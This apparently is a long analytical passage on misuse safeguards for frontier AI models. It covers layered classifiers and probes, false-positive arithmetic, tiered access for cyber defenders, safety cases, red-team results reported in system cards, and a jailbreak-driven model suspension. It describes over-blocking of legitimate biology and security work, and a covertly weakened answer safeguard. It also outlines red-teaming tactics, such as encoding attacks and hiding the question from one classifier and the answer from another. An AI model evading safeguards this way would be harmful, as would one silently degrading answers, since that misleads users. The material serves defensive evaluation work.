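If a pattern seems deliberate, the developer can warn the user, limit the model's help, or ban the user. Mistakenly taking such action is more serious than mistakenly blocking a message. A blocked message might delay a security engineer by a minute, but a ban could stop her working, and her job may involve sending requests that look suspicious. It makes sense to have a person review the evidence before a ban and to let the user appeal. Developers can also reduce the problem by verifying users like her in advance and giving them wider access.

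Enforcement works best against people who need many attempts. Someone who copies a finished jailbreak from a forum may need only one.

### OpenAI's layers for Astra

OpenAI uses a similar set of safeguards for GPT-6 Astra: refusal training, classifiers, and monitoring for abuse afterwards. It had already given GPT-5.6, the model before Astra, classifiers that read activations.

The designs differ in what the initial check looks for. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI's earlier systems started with a fast filter for dangerous topics, such as biology, and ran a classifier that needed more compute only on the exchanges the filter flagged. Anthropic's initial check looks for harmful exchanges and jailbreak attempts. Detecting a topic is easier, but an attacker who disguises the topic might get past the filter and so avoid the classifier too.

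With Astra, OpenAI put more work into the model's own refusals. On its set of cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. The gap may exaggerate the improvement. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes similar fixed tests as made up of prompts designed to break earlier models, so those models do worse on them. OpenAI ran the tests in the system card without its classifiers, so they measure only one layer of the safeguards, the model itself.

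OpenAI also applies stricter safeguards to users it considers high-risk. Astra refuses a broader range of their cyber requests, and the monitors take more of their past conversations into account. This is a sensible middle course between doing nothing and a ban, because a wrongly flagged user loses some help but keeps the account. However, the method depends on OpenAI identifying the right people, and an attacker with a new account has no history to examine.

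### When layers share a weakness

As with the bookshop's refusal training and reply filter, a second safeguard helps only if it catches attacks that the first one misses. If two safeguards each miss 10% of attacks, 1% (10% of 10%) will get past both when their failures are independent, and 10% will when they miss the same attacks.

Real safeguards usually fall somewhere between these extremes. Suppose testers try 1,000 attacks against two safeguards, and 50 of the attacks are in a code that neither safeguard can decode. Each safeguard also misses 50 of the remaining 950, independently of the other. About 53 attacks (5.3%) will get past both. A third safeguard of the same kind would lower this only to about 5%, because it couldn't decode those 50 attacks either. An attacker who discovers the code will succeed every time, however many such safeguards there are.

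Sharma and colleagues measured how much each safeguard reduced harmful answers on a sample of prompts from their red-teaming contest. A model with no safety training gave a harmful answer to about 16% of the prompts, and refusal training reduced this only to 14%. Adding an input classifier reduced the rate to 2%, and adding an output classifier reduced it to 0.5%. The output classifier therefore stopped about three quarters of the harmful answers that the other safeguards had let through, which is strong evidence that it was worth having. The small effect of refusal training is harder to interpret, because many entrants had reworded the questions to look innocent, and a model is least likely to refuse that sort of attack.

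Safeguards tend to share weaknesses when they read the same thing or learn from the same examples. Anthropic's original two classifiers read different texts, but neither saw the whole exchange, so an attacker could hide the question from one and the answer from the other. Cunningham and colleagues found that the errors of the probe and a classifier overlapped less than those of two classifiers. Combining the probe with one classifier also stopped more attacks than combining two classifiers, and took less compute. The probe and the classifier learned from largely the same examples, so the advantage probably comes from the probe reading activations instead of text. If the constitution omitted a harm, both would probably miss it.

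Account monitoring may not be a separate layer of defense from the classifiers. If the monitor counts how often a user triggers the classifiers, a jailbreak that gets past them also gets past the monitor. The monitor will still catch people who trigger the classifiers many times while searching for a jailbreak.

The software that connects the layers can fail too. In Anthropic's first contest, one report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak until staff found a programming error. After the output classifier flagged the harmful reply, the system still sent the user up to 128 more tokens, an error that testing the classifier alone would not have revealed.

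Before adding a safeguard, a developer should test it on the attacks that got past the existing ones. Its score on all attacks is a poor guide to how much protection it would add, because most of those attacks would have failed without it.

### Training on known attacks alone

Training on the attacks that succeeded is the quickest way to improve a test score, but it can teach a model to refuse one type of request without protecting the information the attacks revealed. If the bookshop trains its assistant on 200 requests for quizzes that revealed endings, the assistant might learn to avoid quizzes. It could then refuse all 200 requests, yet still reveal endings to a customer who asks for a crossword. It might also refuse to write a harmless quiz for a teacher.

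To expose this, the shop needs to hold back whole types of attack for the final test, not just some of the quiz requests. Sharma and colleagues did this with 5,681 jailbreak attempts that used techniques missing from the classifiers' training data. Cunningham and colleagues tested their probe on attacks by people whose work they had never used for training. OpenAI generated half the prompts in each of Astra's fixed jailbreak tests with an attacking model that wasn't used in training.

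Even then, a fixed set can't adapt to the defence, so OpenAI also used automated attackers that read Astra's answers and changed their approach over several turns. Astra passed only if it gave no harmful help in any of the attacker's permitted attempts. OpenAI reports that Astra did better than earlier models against attackers quite different from those used in training.

Adaptive attackers have beaten defences that passed fixed tests, so developers need to test repeatedly with new attacks and, preferably, new attackers. Cunningham and colleagues warn that relying only on synthetic tests can lead a developer to overfit its safeguards to a limited set of cases. The old attacks are still worth keeping. OpenAI reruns them to check that repaired weaknesses haven't returned, and holds new rounds of red teaming to look for others. A developer should do both whenever it changes the model, a classifier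 or a threshold, including when it hurriedly retrains a classifier after someone reports a jailbreak.

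## Setting how much to block and who gets wider access

A classifier's developer has to choose its threshold, the score at which the system blocks an exchange. Suppose the bookshop's filter scores replies from 0 to 100. With the threshold at 90, it blocks replies that plainly name the murderer but lets hints through. At 40, it blocks most hints but also the schoolboy's answer about Julius Caesar. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, so the shop needs a better filter to reduce both at once.

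### Why most alarms are false

Harmful requests are rare, so even an accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms. Suppose a model receives a million requests, ten of them harmful, and its classifier catches 95% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.5% of the harmless ones. On average, it will catch 9.5 harmful requests and flag about 5,000 harmless ones. If the developer can cut the false positive rate to 0.05% without missing more harmful requests, false alarms fall to about 500.

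| Harmless requests flagged | False alarms | Harmful requests caught | Flags that are correct | Time to review every flag, at five minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | About 5,000 | 9.5 | 1 in 527 | 417 hours |
| 0.05% | About 500 | 9.5 | 1 in 54 | 42 hours |

This problem would not show up in a test where half the requests were harmful, because about 99.5% of the same classifier's flags would be correct, even at the higher false positive rate. Evaluators therefore need to measure false positives on ordinary traffic.

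Catching the last few harmful requests can mean blocking many more harmless ones. Raising the detection rate from 95% to 99% would catch only 0.4 more harmful requests per million requests. If that meant raising the false positive rate from 0.05% to 0.5%, the developer would block about 11,000 more harmless requests for each extra harmful one it caught. That may be justified to stop a model from helping someone make nerve agents, but not to stop it from revealing the ending of a detective novel.

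Let *p* be the chance that a flagged request is harmful, *H* the damage from answering a harmful request, and *B* the damage from blocking a harmless one. Blocking flagged requests does more good than harm on average if

*pH* > (1 − *p*)*B*

At the 0.5% rate there are about 526 false alarms for every correct flag, so *H* must be at least 526 times *B*. Serious help with a biological weapon easily meets that condition, so automatic blocking can be reasonable even when nearly every block is a mistake.

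Having people review every flag is harder to justify. A service with 100 million requests a day and a 0.5% false positive rate would need about 5,200 reviewers working eight-hour shifts. Reviewers who see hundreds of false alarms in a row may also miss a real one. It makes more sense to have a second classifier check the flags and send people only the most worrying cases.

A single flag is very weak evidence for banning an account. At the 0.5% rate, someone who sends 200 harmless requests a month has a 63% chance of being flagged at least once. Requiring three flags lowers the chance of a wrongful ban to 8%, but only if false alarms fall on users at random. In practice they fall mostly on people such as security engineers, so a rule that only counted flags would ban these people first.

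### Anthropic's safety margin for Fable 5

Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless. This safety margin catches more harmful requests and also gives some protection against jailbreaks, because an attacker who gets only slightly past the classifier reaches material that is unlikely to do much damage.

Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model because it had concluded that the underlying model could give attackers help in cybersecurity and biology that they couldn't get elsewhere. At launch in June 2026, it blocked almost all biology requests. Anthropic says that refining the classifier first would have delayed the release by weeks or months, including for people who had no interest in biology.

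The boundary is hard to draw in biology because useful research can involve dangerous materials. Makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect people from. Scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, after isolating a component of snake venom that makes blood pressure drop sharply.

Anthropic reported at launch that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. This figure includes users who never asked about biology or security, so a biologist could have triggered the safeguards in nearly every session without raising the average much.

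Researchers and security professionals objected quickly. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* described a backlash over the rerouting of biology, chemistry and security questions to an older model. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) quoted Behnam Neyshabur, a former Anthropic researcher, who complained that the restrictions would hinder work on cancer and Alzheimer's disease. Andrej Karpathy, who had just joined Anthropic, praised the model but called its safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch". Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders were getting high refusal rates from the leading models, not only Anthropic's.

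### How Anthropic reduced harmless blocks

On 7 August, Anthropic announced a new biology classifier for Fable 5. Staff had rewritten the classifier's constitution, its list of allowed and forbidden content, to describe harmless uses in more detail. They consulted experts inside and outside the company, produced new training data and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, biology requests triggered a switch to the weaker model about 85% less often. Users could now ask Fable 5 to interpret lab results or explain symptoms, and doctors could get more help with clinical work. The classifier still blocked requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design, so professional biologists benefited much less.

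The 85% figure doesn't show how much protection Anthropic gave up, if any. Anthropic reduced blocks both by training a classifier that better separates harmful from harmless requests and by allowing more requests near the boundary. It says it checked that the new classifier still generally triggered on harmful and dual-use research, but it didn't publish the shares of harmful requests that the old and new versions missed. An outside evaluator could measure those shares by running the same disguised harmful requests on both.

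Anthropic later made a similar change in cybersecurity, where its fix for a reported jailbreak had added false positives. In *Made with Fable 5.1*, Anthropic told users of Claude Code, its programming tool, to expect about 60% fewer interventions per session than with the previous safeguards on Fable 5. It also described the change as 60% fewer false positives, which is a slightly different measure. Part of the drop came from a policy change, because Anthropic now lets Fable 5.1 look for software vulnerabilities, though not write exploits for them. The classifier may therefore now be right to allow a request that a tester would have expected it to block in July.

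Anthropic still kept a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1 because the model was better at cyber tasks. Its safeguards trigger less often than Fable 5's did at launch but more often than those of Claude Opus 5, a less capable model.

### Refusing, using a weaker model, and telling the user

A developer can also reduce the damage from each false positive by changing what happens after a block. An outright refusal is simple and gives an attacker nothing, but it also leaves a doctor with a harmless question without an answer. With Fable 5, Anthropic passes blocked requests to a weaker model and tells the user, so the doctor still gets an answer, though perhaps a slightly worse one.

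Sending blocked requests to a weaker model is only safe if that model can't provide the dangerous help itself. The developer therefore has to test the weaker model on the requests it will receive, and repeat the tests whenever a different model takes its place. Anthropic initially used Claude Opus 4.8 for Fable 5's blocked biology requests and later switched to the newer Opus 5.

Falling back to a weaker model still reduces performance. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards, but Anthropic reports that Fable scores 55.8% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a programming test, while Mythos scores 60.9%. The safeguards probably account for most of that gap and so lower scores on a test of ordinary professional skill as well as on tests of hacking.

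Telling users about a block lets them rephrase the request, report a mistake or use another tool. But attackers also learn that an attempt has failed, which helps them plan the next one. This is an argument for hiding safeguards, as Anthropic briefly did when it weakened Fable 5's answers about developing advanced language models. Anthropic estimated that this would affect only 0.03% of traffic, but a hidden safeguard can damage trust far beyond the requests it affects, because any AI researcher who got a poor answer could reasonably wonder whether the model had failed or its answer had been deliberately weakened. Goldman reports that critics thought a tool should either do what the user asked or make clear that it wouldn't. They were right, at least for a product that people pay to rely on.

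### Different safeguards for different users

The main alternative to a single threshold is tiered access, where the developer checks who users are and applies lighter safeguards to some of them. A bank's security team and an anonymous new customer may send the same request, but the team is much less likely to be planning a crime. A flag on the team's request is therefore even more likely to be a false alarm, and blocking the request does more damage because the team needs the answer to protect the bank.

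Anthropic started with a small group when it launched Project Glasswing in April 2026. The project gave Claude Mythos Preview to partners including Apple, Google and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software (Anthropic, *Project Glasswing*, 2026). In June these partners could upgrade to Claude Mythos 5, the same model as Fable 5 but without the cyber safeguards. Anthropic planned a separate programme for biologists, which would lift the biology and chemistry safeguards but keep the cyber ones.

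In August, OpenAI divided its Daybreak programme into two tiers. In October, Anthropic merged Glasswing with its Cyber Verification Program and created three tiers.

| Tier | Work it is meant for | Who can apply |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Investigating incidents, analysing malware, confirming vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits | Organisations, for up to 75 users |
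| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations, for up to 25 users, after a review involving the US government |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Finding vulnerabilities, analysing malware, responding to incidents | Organisations and individuals |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Advanced vulnerability research, testing exploits, red teaming | Organisations and individuals |

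What users can do depends heavily on their access tier. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports a test in which Claude Opus 5.5 tried ten multistage cyber operations five times each. With the ordinary safeguards, the classifiers blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. Under Defense Access, they blocked 46 and the other four succeeded. Under Red Team Access, they blocked none and 34 succeeded. This 68% success rate is almost the same as the 67.6% that Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports for Opus 5.5 without safeguards on the same benchmark. Red Team Access therefore seems to remove nearly all the protection for this kind of work, which makes vetting applicants very important.

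Removing filters isn't always enough to widen access, because the model itself may still refuse. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes an internal test using advanced requests, such as asking for ways to bypass authentication. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with its normal safeguards and 2.0% under Daybreak Blue, which removes the system's filters but not the model's own refusal training. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI had trained to refuse less and offered only under Daybreak Red, completed 95.0%. The test used only the most sensitive kinds of request, so Daybreak Blue may still help considerably with everyday defensive work.

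### The case for tiered access

Defenders need these capabilities to find flaws before attackers do. Glasswing partners used Mythos models to find at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities in their own systems between April and July, according to Anthropic figures reported by Help Net Security. Anthropic found another 5,500 in open-source software by October. More than 33,000 of the vulnerabilities were critical or high in severity.

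OpenAI says its researchers used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find two flaws that an attacker could have combined in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. The researchers reported the flaws to Google, which issued a fix. These are the companies' own accounts, and attackers can still use a flaw until someone repairs it. The totals also don't show how many of the flaws a generally available model would have found. But even if it would have found half of them, defenders gained a great deal from wider access.

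### Errors in vetting

Vetting is a kind of classifier, with the same two errors. Suppose 10,000 people apply, ten of them criminals, and reviewers reject nine of the criminals and 2% of the honest applicants. Reviewers would then approve one criminal and turn away about 200 honest people. The one mistaken approval could be worse than failing to block a single harmful request, because the criminal keeps the lighter safeguards until someone notices.

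The evidence companies collect establishes an applicant's identity and competence better than their good intentions. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) asks individuals for a government photo ID and possibly a live selfie, and aims to decide on Defense Access within two days. A penetration testing firm applying for Red Team Access can offer a professional accreditation or a recent credit for finding a vulnerability, but a skilled criminal might have either. Someone could also steal an approved user's account or bribe an employee.

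Anthropic and OpenAI therefore add other protections. OpenAI monitors use and requires individual Daybreak members to have hardware security keys. Anthropic generally requires participants to let it retain their data so it can look for misuse. It also prohibits some activities, such as extortion and denial-of-service attacks, in every tier. Evaluations of these programmes should also test the vetting, by submitting false applications with the company's permission and counting how many succeed.

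### Who decides, and who is left out

Tiered access gives AI companies considerable power over the security industry. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. A security firm without access has to compete with rivals that have it, and the AI companies that decide who gets access also make money from selling it. Anthropic has since published its entry requirements, which makes the process less arbitrary, but it alone decides whether to narrow or withdraw access when it sees activity that violates its policies.

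Access can also depend on location. When Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, only a set of US organisations could use it, although hospitals elsewhere face the same attackers. Customers of approved security firms can benefit indirectly, but they don't control the model. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* says that access stays with the approved partner.

Independent researchers have the most reason to complain, because Anthropic lets them apply only for Defense Access, not Red Team Access, however good their record is. A small testing firm without the usual accreditations can apply for Red Team Access if it has been registered for a year, has two certified testers and supplies proof of recent work. Entry to the lowest tier can be quick. AppSec Santa (2026) reports that, under an earlier version of the programme, Anthropic approved a researcher the same day Claude's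 safeguards blocked them.

Anthropic has a reason to be cautious about admitting individuals, since an organisation usually has more to lose and can supervise its staff. But OpenAI accepts approved individuals in both Daybreak tiers, so excluding all individuals isn't the only workable policy. Anthropic could admit those with a long public record of responsible disclosure and let them test only systems whose owners have confirmed the test.

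## Deciding whether the evidence supports release

Deciding whether to release a model requires judgment as well as test results. If experts needed 40 hours to find a universal jailbreak, somebody still has to judge whether 40 hours is long enough. That depends on how many people would try, how many would give up sooner, and how much harm the rest could do.

### The AI Security Institute's five steps

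In *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*, the AI Security Institute (AISI) recommends that developers work towards this decision in five steps. AISI published the steps along with a template of questions for developers to answer.

The developer starts by stating a requirement for its safeguards. A usage policy usually forbids users from doing something with the model, such as carrying out cyberattacks. AISI would rewrite this to require that the safeguards prevent it, and would add which attackers the developer has in mind and what it assumes about them. If someone then gets the model's help with an attack, the user has broken the policy and the developer has failed to meet its requirement.

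Next, the developer lists its safeguards, though it can keep commercially sensitive details from some readers. It then gathers evidence, such as red-team results for the whole system and for individual safeguards, scores on fixed sets of prompts, and results from automated attacks. AISI wants outsiders either to collect some of this evidence or to assess what the developer collected. The fourth step is to plan repeat assessments, because new jailbreaks can make a good result obsolete. Finally, the developer combines the evidence and the plan into a written justification. AISI suggests showing it to outside critics and publishing it, with redactions if necessary.

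However, AISI leaves the developer to set the requirement and judge whether the evidence meets it. A developer could therefore follow all five steps and still carefully justify weak safeguards.

### A safety case that relies on safeguards

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, distinguishes two kinds of safety case. In an inability case, the developer argues that the model can't do the dangerous thing. If the model can do it, the developer has to argue that safeguards keep attackers from using the ability. Anthropic needed both arguments for Claude Fable 5.1. It judged, with some uncertainty, that the model couldn't replace the rare experts needed to develop a new biological or chemical weapon. But the model could help people make known weapons, so Anthropic kept the biological safeguards it had used for Fable 5.

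Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), some of whom work at AISI, work through the second kind of argument for an imaginary developer in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*. The developer wants to show that releasing its model adds no more than a stated amount of expected harm. The attackers are novices with less than $30,000 who spend more than two weeks on an attempt. In *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, AISI introduced the paper as a further step after its own principles.

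Experts write a representative set of harmful requests, and red teamers try to get the model to answer them. After each hour of work, the developer records how many requests each red teamer has got the model to answer. An answer scores 0 if it is useless and 1 if it is as helpful as the unguarded model's. Banning the red teamers would keep interrupting the test, so the developer instead tells them when it would have banned them and adds time to their recorded hours. A separate team works out how much time to add by trying to open new accounts despite the identity checks.

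The developer then converts time into risk:

*R* = *aD* ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

Here *a* is the expected number of attempts a year and *D* is the expected damage from a successful one. The function *f*(*t*) describes how much time novices are willing to spend, and *p*(*t*) is the chance that someone who spends time *t* succeeds. To find the risk that the release adds, the developer calculates *R* with the safeguarded model on the market and subtracts the *R* of a world without the model.

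Safeguards lower this risk by making an attempt take longer. Suppose a novice needs answers to 60 requests and can make use of two a day. With an unguarded model, this takes 30 days. If jailbreaking takes another 50 days, he needs 80 days to reach the same chance of success, and someone who would have given up after two months never gets there. In symbols,

*p*ₛ(*r*/*Q* + *E*) = *p*ᵤ(*r*/*Q*)

where *p*ₛ applies to the safeguarded model and *p*ᵤ to the unguarded one, *r* is the number of requests, *Q* is the number a novice uses per day, and *E* is the time spent getting past the safeguards.

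Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model with highly uncertain inputs and admit that some of its assumptions are false, but they think a rough model is generally better than none and that a developer can choose cautious values. An error that doubles *a* or *D* also doubles the estimated risk with and without safeguards, so the percentage by which the safeguards reduce it stays the same. A wrong guess about novices' patience changes both the risk and that percentage. Good data on patience will be hard to get because people planning to build a weapon are unlikely to answer surveys.

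The finished safety case is a tree of claims on which the overall conclusion depends. These include claims that the requests are representative, that the red teamers are at least as skilled and well equipped as the attackers, and that the model behaves in tests as it will after release. A reviewer who doubts the conclusion can point to the claim that lacks evidence. This is probably the method's main advantage over a single risk figure, which a reader can only accept or reject.

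### What a published jailbreak does to the estimate

A simpler invented example shows how fragile such an estimate can be. Suppose 10,000 people a year want to misuse a model. The company estimates from its red-team results that 2% of them, or 200 people, would make the effort needed to find a jailbreak, and that it would ban half of those before they found one, leaving 100 who would succeed. The company has decided to release the model if it expects no more than 250 successes a year.

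Then one of the 100 posts a working prompt on a forum.

| | Before publication | After publication |
|---|---|---|
| Would-be misusers a year | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Share willing to make the effort | 2% | 60% |
| Share of those whom the company bans first | 50% | 10% |
| Successes a year, at this rate | 100 | 5,400 |

The 60% and 10% are guesses, but both would probably move in these directions after someone publishes a jailbreak that is easy to copy. Far more people will paste a prompt than spend weeks devising one, and bans do little to stop someone who needs only one attempt. The red team's measurement of the effort needed to find a jailbreak, even if accurate, no longer applies to most attackers, because they can copy the published one.

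The number of successful misusers now depends on how quickly the company responds. If misusers arrive evenly through the year and a fix restores the old rate, the year's total is about 144 with a fix within three days and about 540 with a fix after a month. To stay below 250, the company would have to deploy the fix within about ten days.

The company should not assume that nobody will publish a jailbreak. If each of the 100 successful misusers had a 1% chance of posting the technique, the chance that at least one would do so would be 63% (1 − 0.99^100). Researchers and hobbyists who mean no harm post jailbreaks too. Before release, the company should therefore test how quickly it can repair its safeguards and include the result in the evidence for release.

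Clymer and colleagues simulate a universal jailbreak appearing after launch, using illustrative figures. In their simulation, the risk takes three months to cross the threshold, because novices with a jailbreak still have to do weeks or months of other work. A developer that can repair the safeguards or restrict access within one month would therefore act before the risk crosses the threshold. To notice the problem early, the hypothetical developer keeps its red team working after launch and lets it buy jailbreaks on black markets. Clymer and colleagues also recommend practising the response before launch, but they leave open what to do about harms that an attacker could cause within days or with a handful of requests.

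### GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5

Developers publish much of their evidence in system cards, which are reports on a model's tests and safeguards, usually released with the model. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), AISI's experts took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for the model's cyber safeguards. With it, they got harmful content in response to every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had supplied, including in longer tasks where the model acts as an agent. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but AISI couldn't verify that the final safeguards worked because the version OpenAI provided had a configuration problem.

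OpenAI released the model after an internal advisory group found that the safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk. OpenAI also had evidence from other outside red teamers, whose verified high-severity cyber jailbreaks no longer worked on the launch version. This evidence does not show whether AISI's jailbreak, or a variation on it, still worked.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 reports that AISI found a jailbreak within a few hours, while bounty hunters spent about 1,000 hours attacking the cyber safeguards without finding a universal one. These findings seem to contradict each other. The table lists them with the results of other outside testers named in the card.

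| Testers | What they attacked | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Fable 5 with its final launch safeguards | A few hours, then about two more days | Answers to single cyber questions, then some harmful steps in longer tasks, but no reliable completion |
| Public bounty | Claude Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts, or roughly 1,000 hours | Two narrow jailbreaks |
| Private bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreak |
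| Trajectory Labs | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Five days adapting one attack, and about five on another | An exploit for a Firefox flaw and some simpler tasks, but no universal jailbreak |
| 10a Labs | The classifiers, on a ransomware task | About 20 hours | No jailbreak |

The two claims are compatible because they concern different systems and different kinds of success. The bounty hunters spent their 1,000 hours on an older model, Opus 4.8, with the same classifier as Fable 5 but a different probe. They had no API access, which ruled out highly automated attacks, and couldn't return to an earlier point in a conversation after a block. AISI combined manual and automated methods and had cybersecurity experts.

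Anthropic defines a universal jailbreak as one that unblocks most or all cyber tasks, and its testers had to complete whole tasks, such as compromising a target system. AISI's first successful jailbreak worked on single questions about subjects such as finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. It may well have been universal by NIST's looser definition, which only requires an attack to work on a range of separate queries, although AISI's statement doesn't use the word. Anthropic's claim is accurate, but it doesn't mean that Fable 5 withstood 1,000 hours of expert attack.

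Anthropic also wrote that it expected the classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts. Attackers got a harmful answer within a few hours, but they had not reliably completed a long task by the time Anthropic launched the model, when AISI's work was still unfinished. Anthropic did not specify which of these would count as failure, so no one can check whether its expectation was met.

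In its statement to Anthropic, AISI warned against concluding that Fable 5 was harder to break than GPT-5.5. AISI had little time and had to adapt its methods to longer tasks, so the hours it spent don't measure the models' relative strength.

Tests with known jailbreaks also gave different results. An unnamed partner of Anthropic's tried 30 public jailbreaks on single harmful requests about cyberattacks, and Fable 5 complied with none. Hall (2026) reports in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* that the security company 0DIN had 11 known jailbreaks that worked on Fable 5 on its first day. 0DIN has a commercial interest in such findings, and the two testers may have used different jailbreaks or asked about different subjects. But 0DIN counted 91 for Opus 4.8 and 130 for Opus 4.7, so both tests suggest that Anthropic had made real progress.

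### Launches in the second half of 2026

OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 High in both cyber and biology. It used more than 700,000 GPU hours (measured as the equivalent time on Nvidia's older A100 chip) to run an automated search for universal jailbreaks, and planned to keep searching after release.

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, covers two models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI's admission that it had seen "regressions in jailbreak resistance" and had adjusted the point at which both models refuse high-risk requests. He describes the problem as only partly mitigated. The regressions are more serious because OpenAI rated both models Critical in cybersecurity.

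AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), published on 1 December, reports a capability test run with the cyber safeguards off. The results give some idea of what an attacker might gain from a successful jailbreak. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra broke into a well-defended simulated company network in every completed run, at a median of 15.4 hours and $168. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

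The simulated company had no staff responding to attacks, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. Even so, safeguards that were good enough for GPT-5.6 Sol may not be enough for Astra, because an attacker who gets past them could gain much more. A month is also far too long to spend repairing safeguards when an attack may take less than a day.

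### Does red teaming bind anyone?

A company can commission tests, publish the results and release the model whatever the testers found. Feffer and Sinha warned early, in 2024, of this kind of "security theater", and these launches make the criticism more pressing. Before GPT-5.5 came out, outside experts found a jailbreak of the kind the safeguards were meant to prevent. OpenAI released the model without the experts confirming that the company had fixed the problem. Anthropic released Fable 5 before AISI had finished testing it. In reporting these cyber tests, neither company named a result that would have delayed its launch.

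Defenders of red teaming can reply that stated criteria, outside testers and published results have made it more than theatre. OpenAI's framework requires adequate safeguards before the company releases a model as capable as GPT-5.5, and Anthropic published AISI's findings at length although they were awkward for the company. Critics know about both episodes because the developers published them. Outsiders can also set their own criteria, as FAR.AI did with its minimum standard. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* says the standard consists entirely of defences that developers already run in their products, so a company that falls short can't easily claim that it is impractical.

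This argument defends publishing results well, but it is weaker as a defence of the decisions that follow. The developer still decides when to launch, what access testers get and whether the evidence is sufficient. It may also control much of the public record. As of mid-November, AISI's list of its red-team posts had no separate post on Fable 5's safeguards, so Anthropic's card was the main public source on AISI's findings.

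A developer could make a stronger commitment by announcing, before testing, a result that would delay the release. It might promise that if outside experts found a universal jailbreak within 40 hours, it would not launch until the same experts had checked the repair. One unlucky test could then keep a useful model from defenders for weeks, but that risk seems worth accepting for models that OpenAI itself rates Critical.

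### Reading a system card

A reader should first check which system the testers attacked. It may have been an older model, as in Anthropic's public bounty, or a closely related one. OpenAI generally treats GPT-5.5's safety results as strong proxies for those of GPT-5.5 Pro, which uses more computation on each answer. It tests Pro separately only where it thinks the difference could matter. If the developer changed the safeguards after the test, the system card should state who attacked the final version.

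The testers should also have had as much freedom as a real attacker. Anthropic's automated attacker could return to an earlier point after being blocked and split a task into smaller pieces, which the bounty hunters' tools made harder or impossible. It got Fable 5 to complete 5% of a set of short cyber tasks, compared with 57% for Opus 4.8 and 73% for Opus 4.7. Anthropic doesn't consider the 5% a significant weakness, because some of the tasks were simple and had legitimate uses. A reader can't judge that without knowing which tasks the attacker completed.

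Safeguards can have a high block rate and still react late. In Anthropic's test of exploit writing, Fable 5's safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts, but only after 27 turns on average. The important question is how much of the exploit the model had written by then.

Cards also change after publication. Anthropic revised the Fable 5 card twice in June, and OpenAI added information about GPT-5.5's safeguards a day after release, so anyone who relies on a card should note the date of the version they used.

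Finally, the card should explain what the company will do when someone publishes a jailbreak, and how soon. In Fable 5's card, Anthropic promised to "move quickly" if a universal jailbreak became public, but gave no deadline. In the invented example, taking a month to respond instead of three days led to about 400 more successful misusers.

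## The suspension of Claude Fable 5 over a reported jailbreak

Fable 5 went offline three days after launch because the US government imposed export controls over a jailbreak reported by Amazon's researchers. The government considered the jailbreak serious enough to justify the controls, which it had never before used to halt a commercial AI model already in wide public use. Anthropic had promised to move quickly if a universal jailbreak became public, but the researchers had disclosed this one privately, and Anthropic considered it narrow.

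### From launch to withdrawal

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026, along with Mythos 5, the less restricted version for selected partners. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had notified the government of the launch several times and that nobody had objected (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026).

Soon after the launch, a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator made the first jailbreak claim, posting screenshots of answers about cybersecurity, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports the company's reply that the hacker had only coaxed the model past its own refusals, without defeating the separate classifiers. Anthropic added that some of the answers hadn't come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general, publicly available information.

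The dispute is partly about words. Anthropic lists refusal training among Fable 5's defences, so someone who gets past a refusal has defeated one safeguard, even if the classifiers still work. Whether the answers were harmless is a question of fact, but the evidence for Anthropic's view is its own review. Claude Opus 4.8 could plausibly have written some of the answers, because Fable 5 passed blocked requests to it. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that even professional testers couldn't readily tell which model they were getting.

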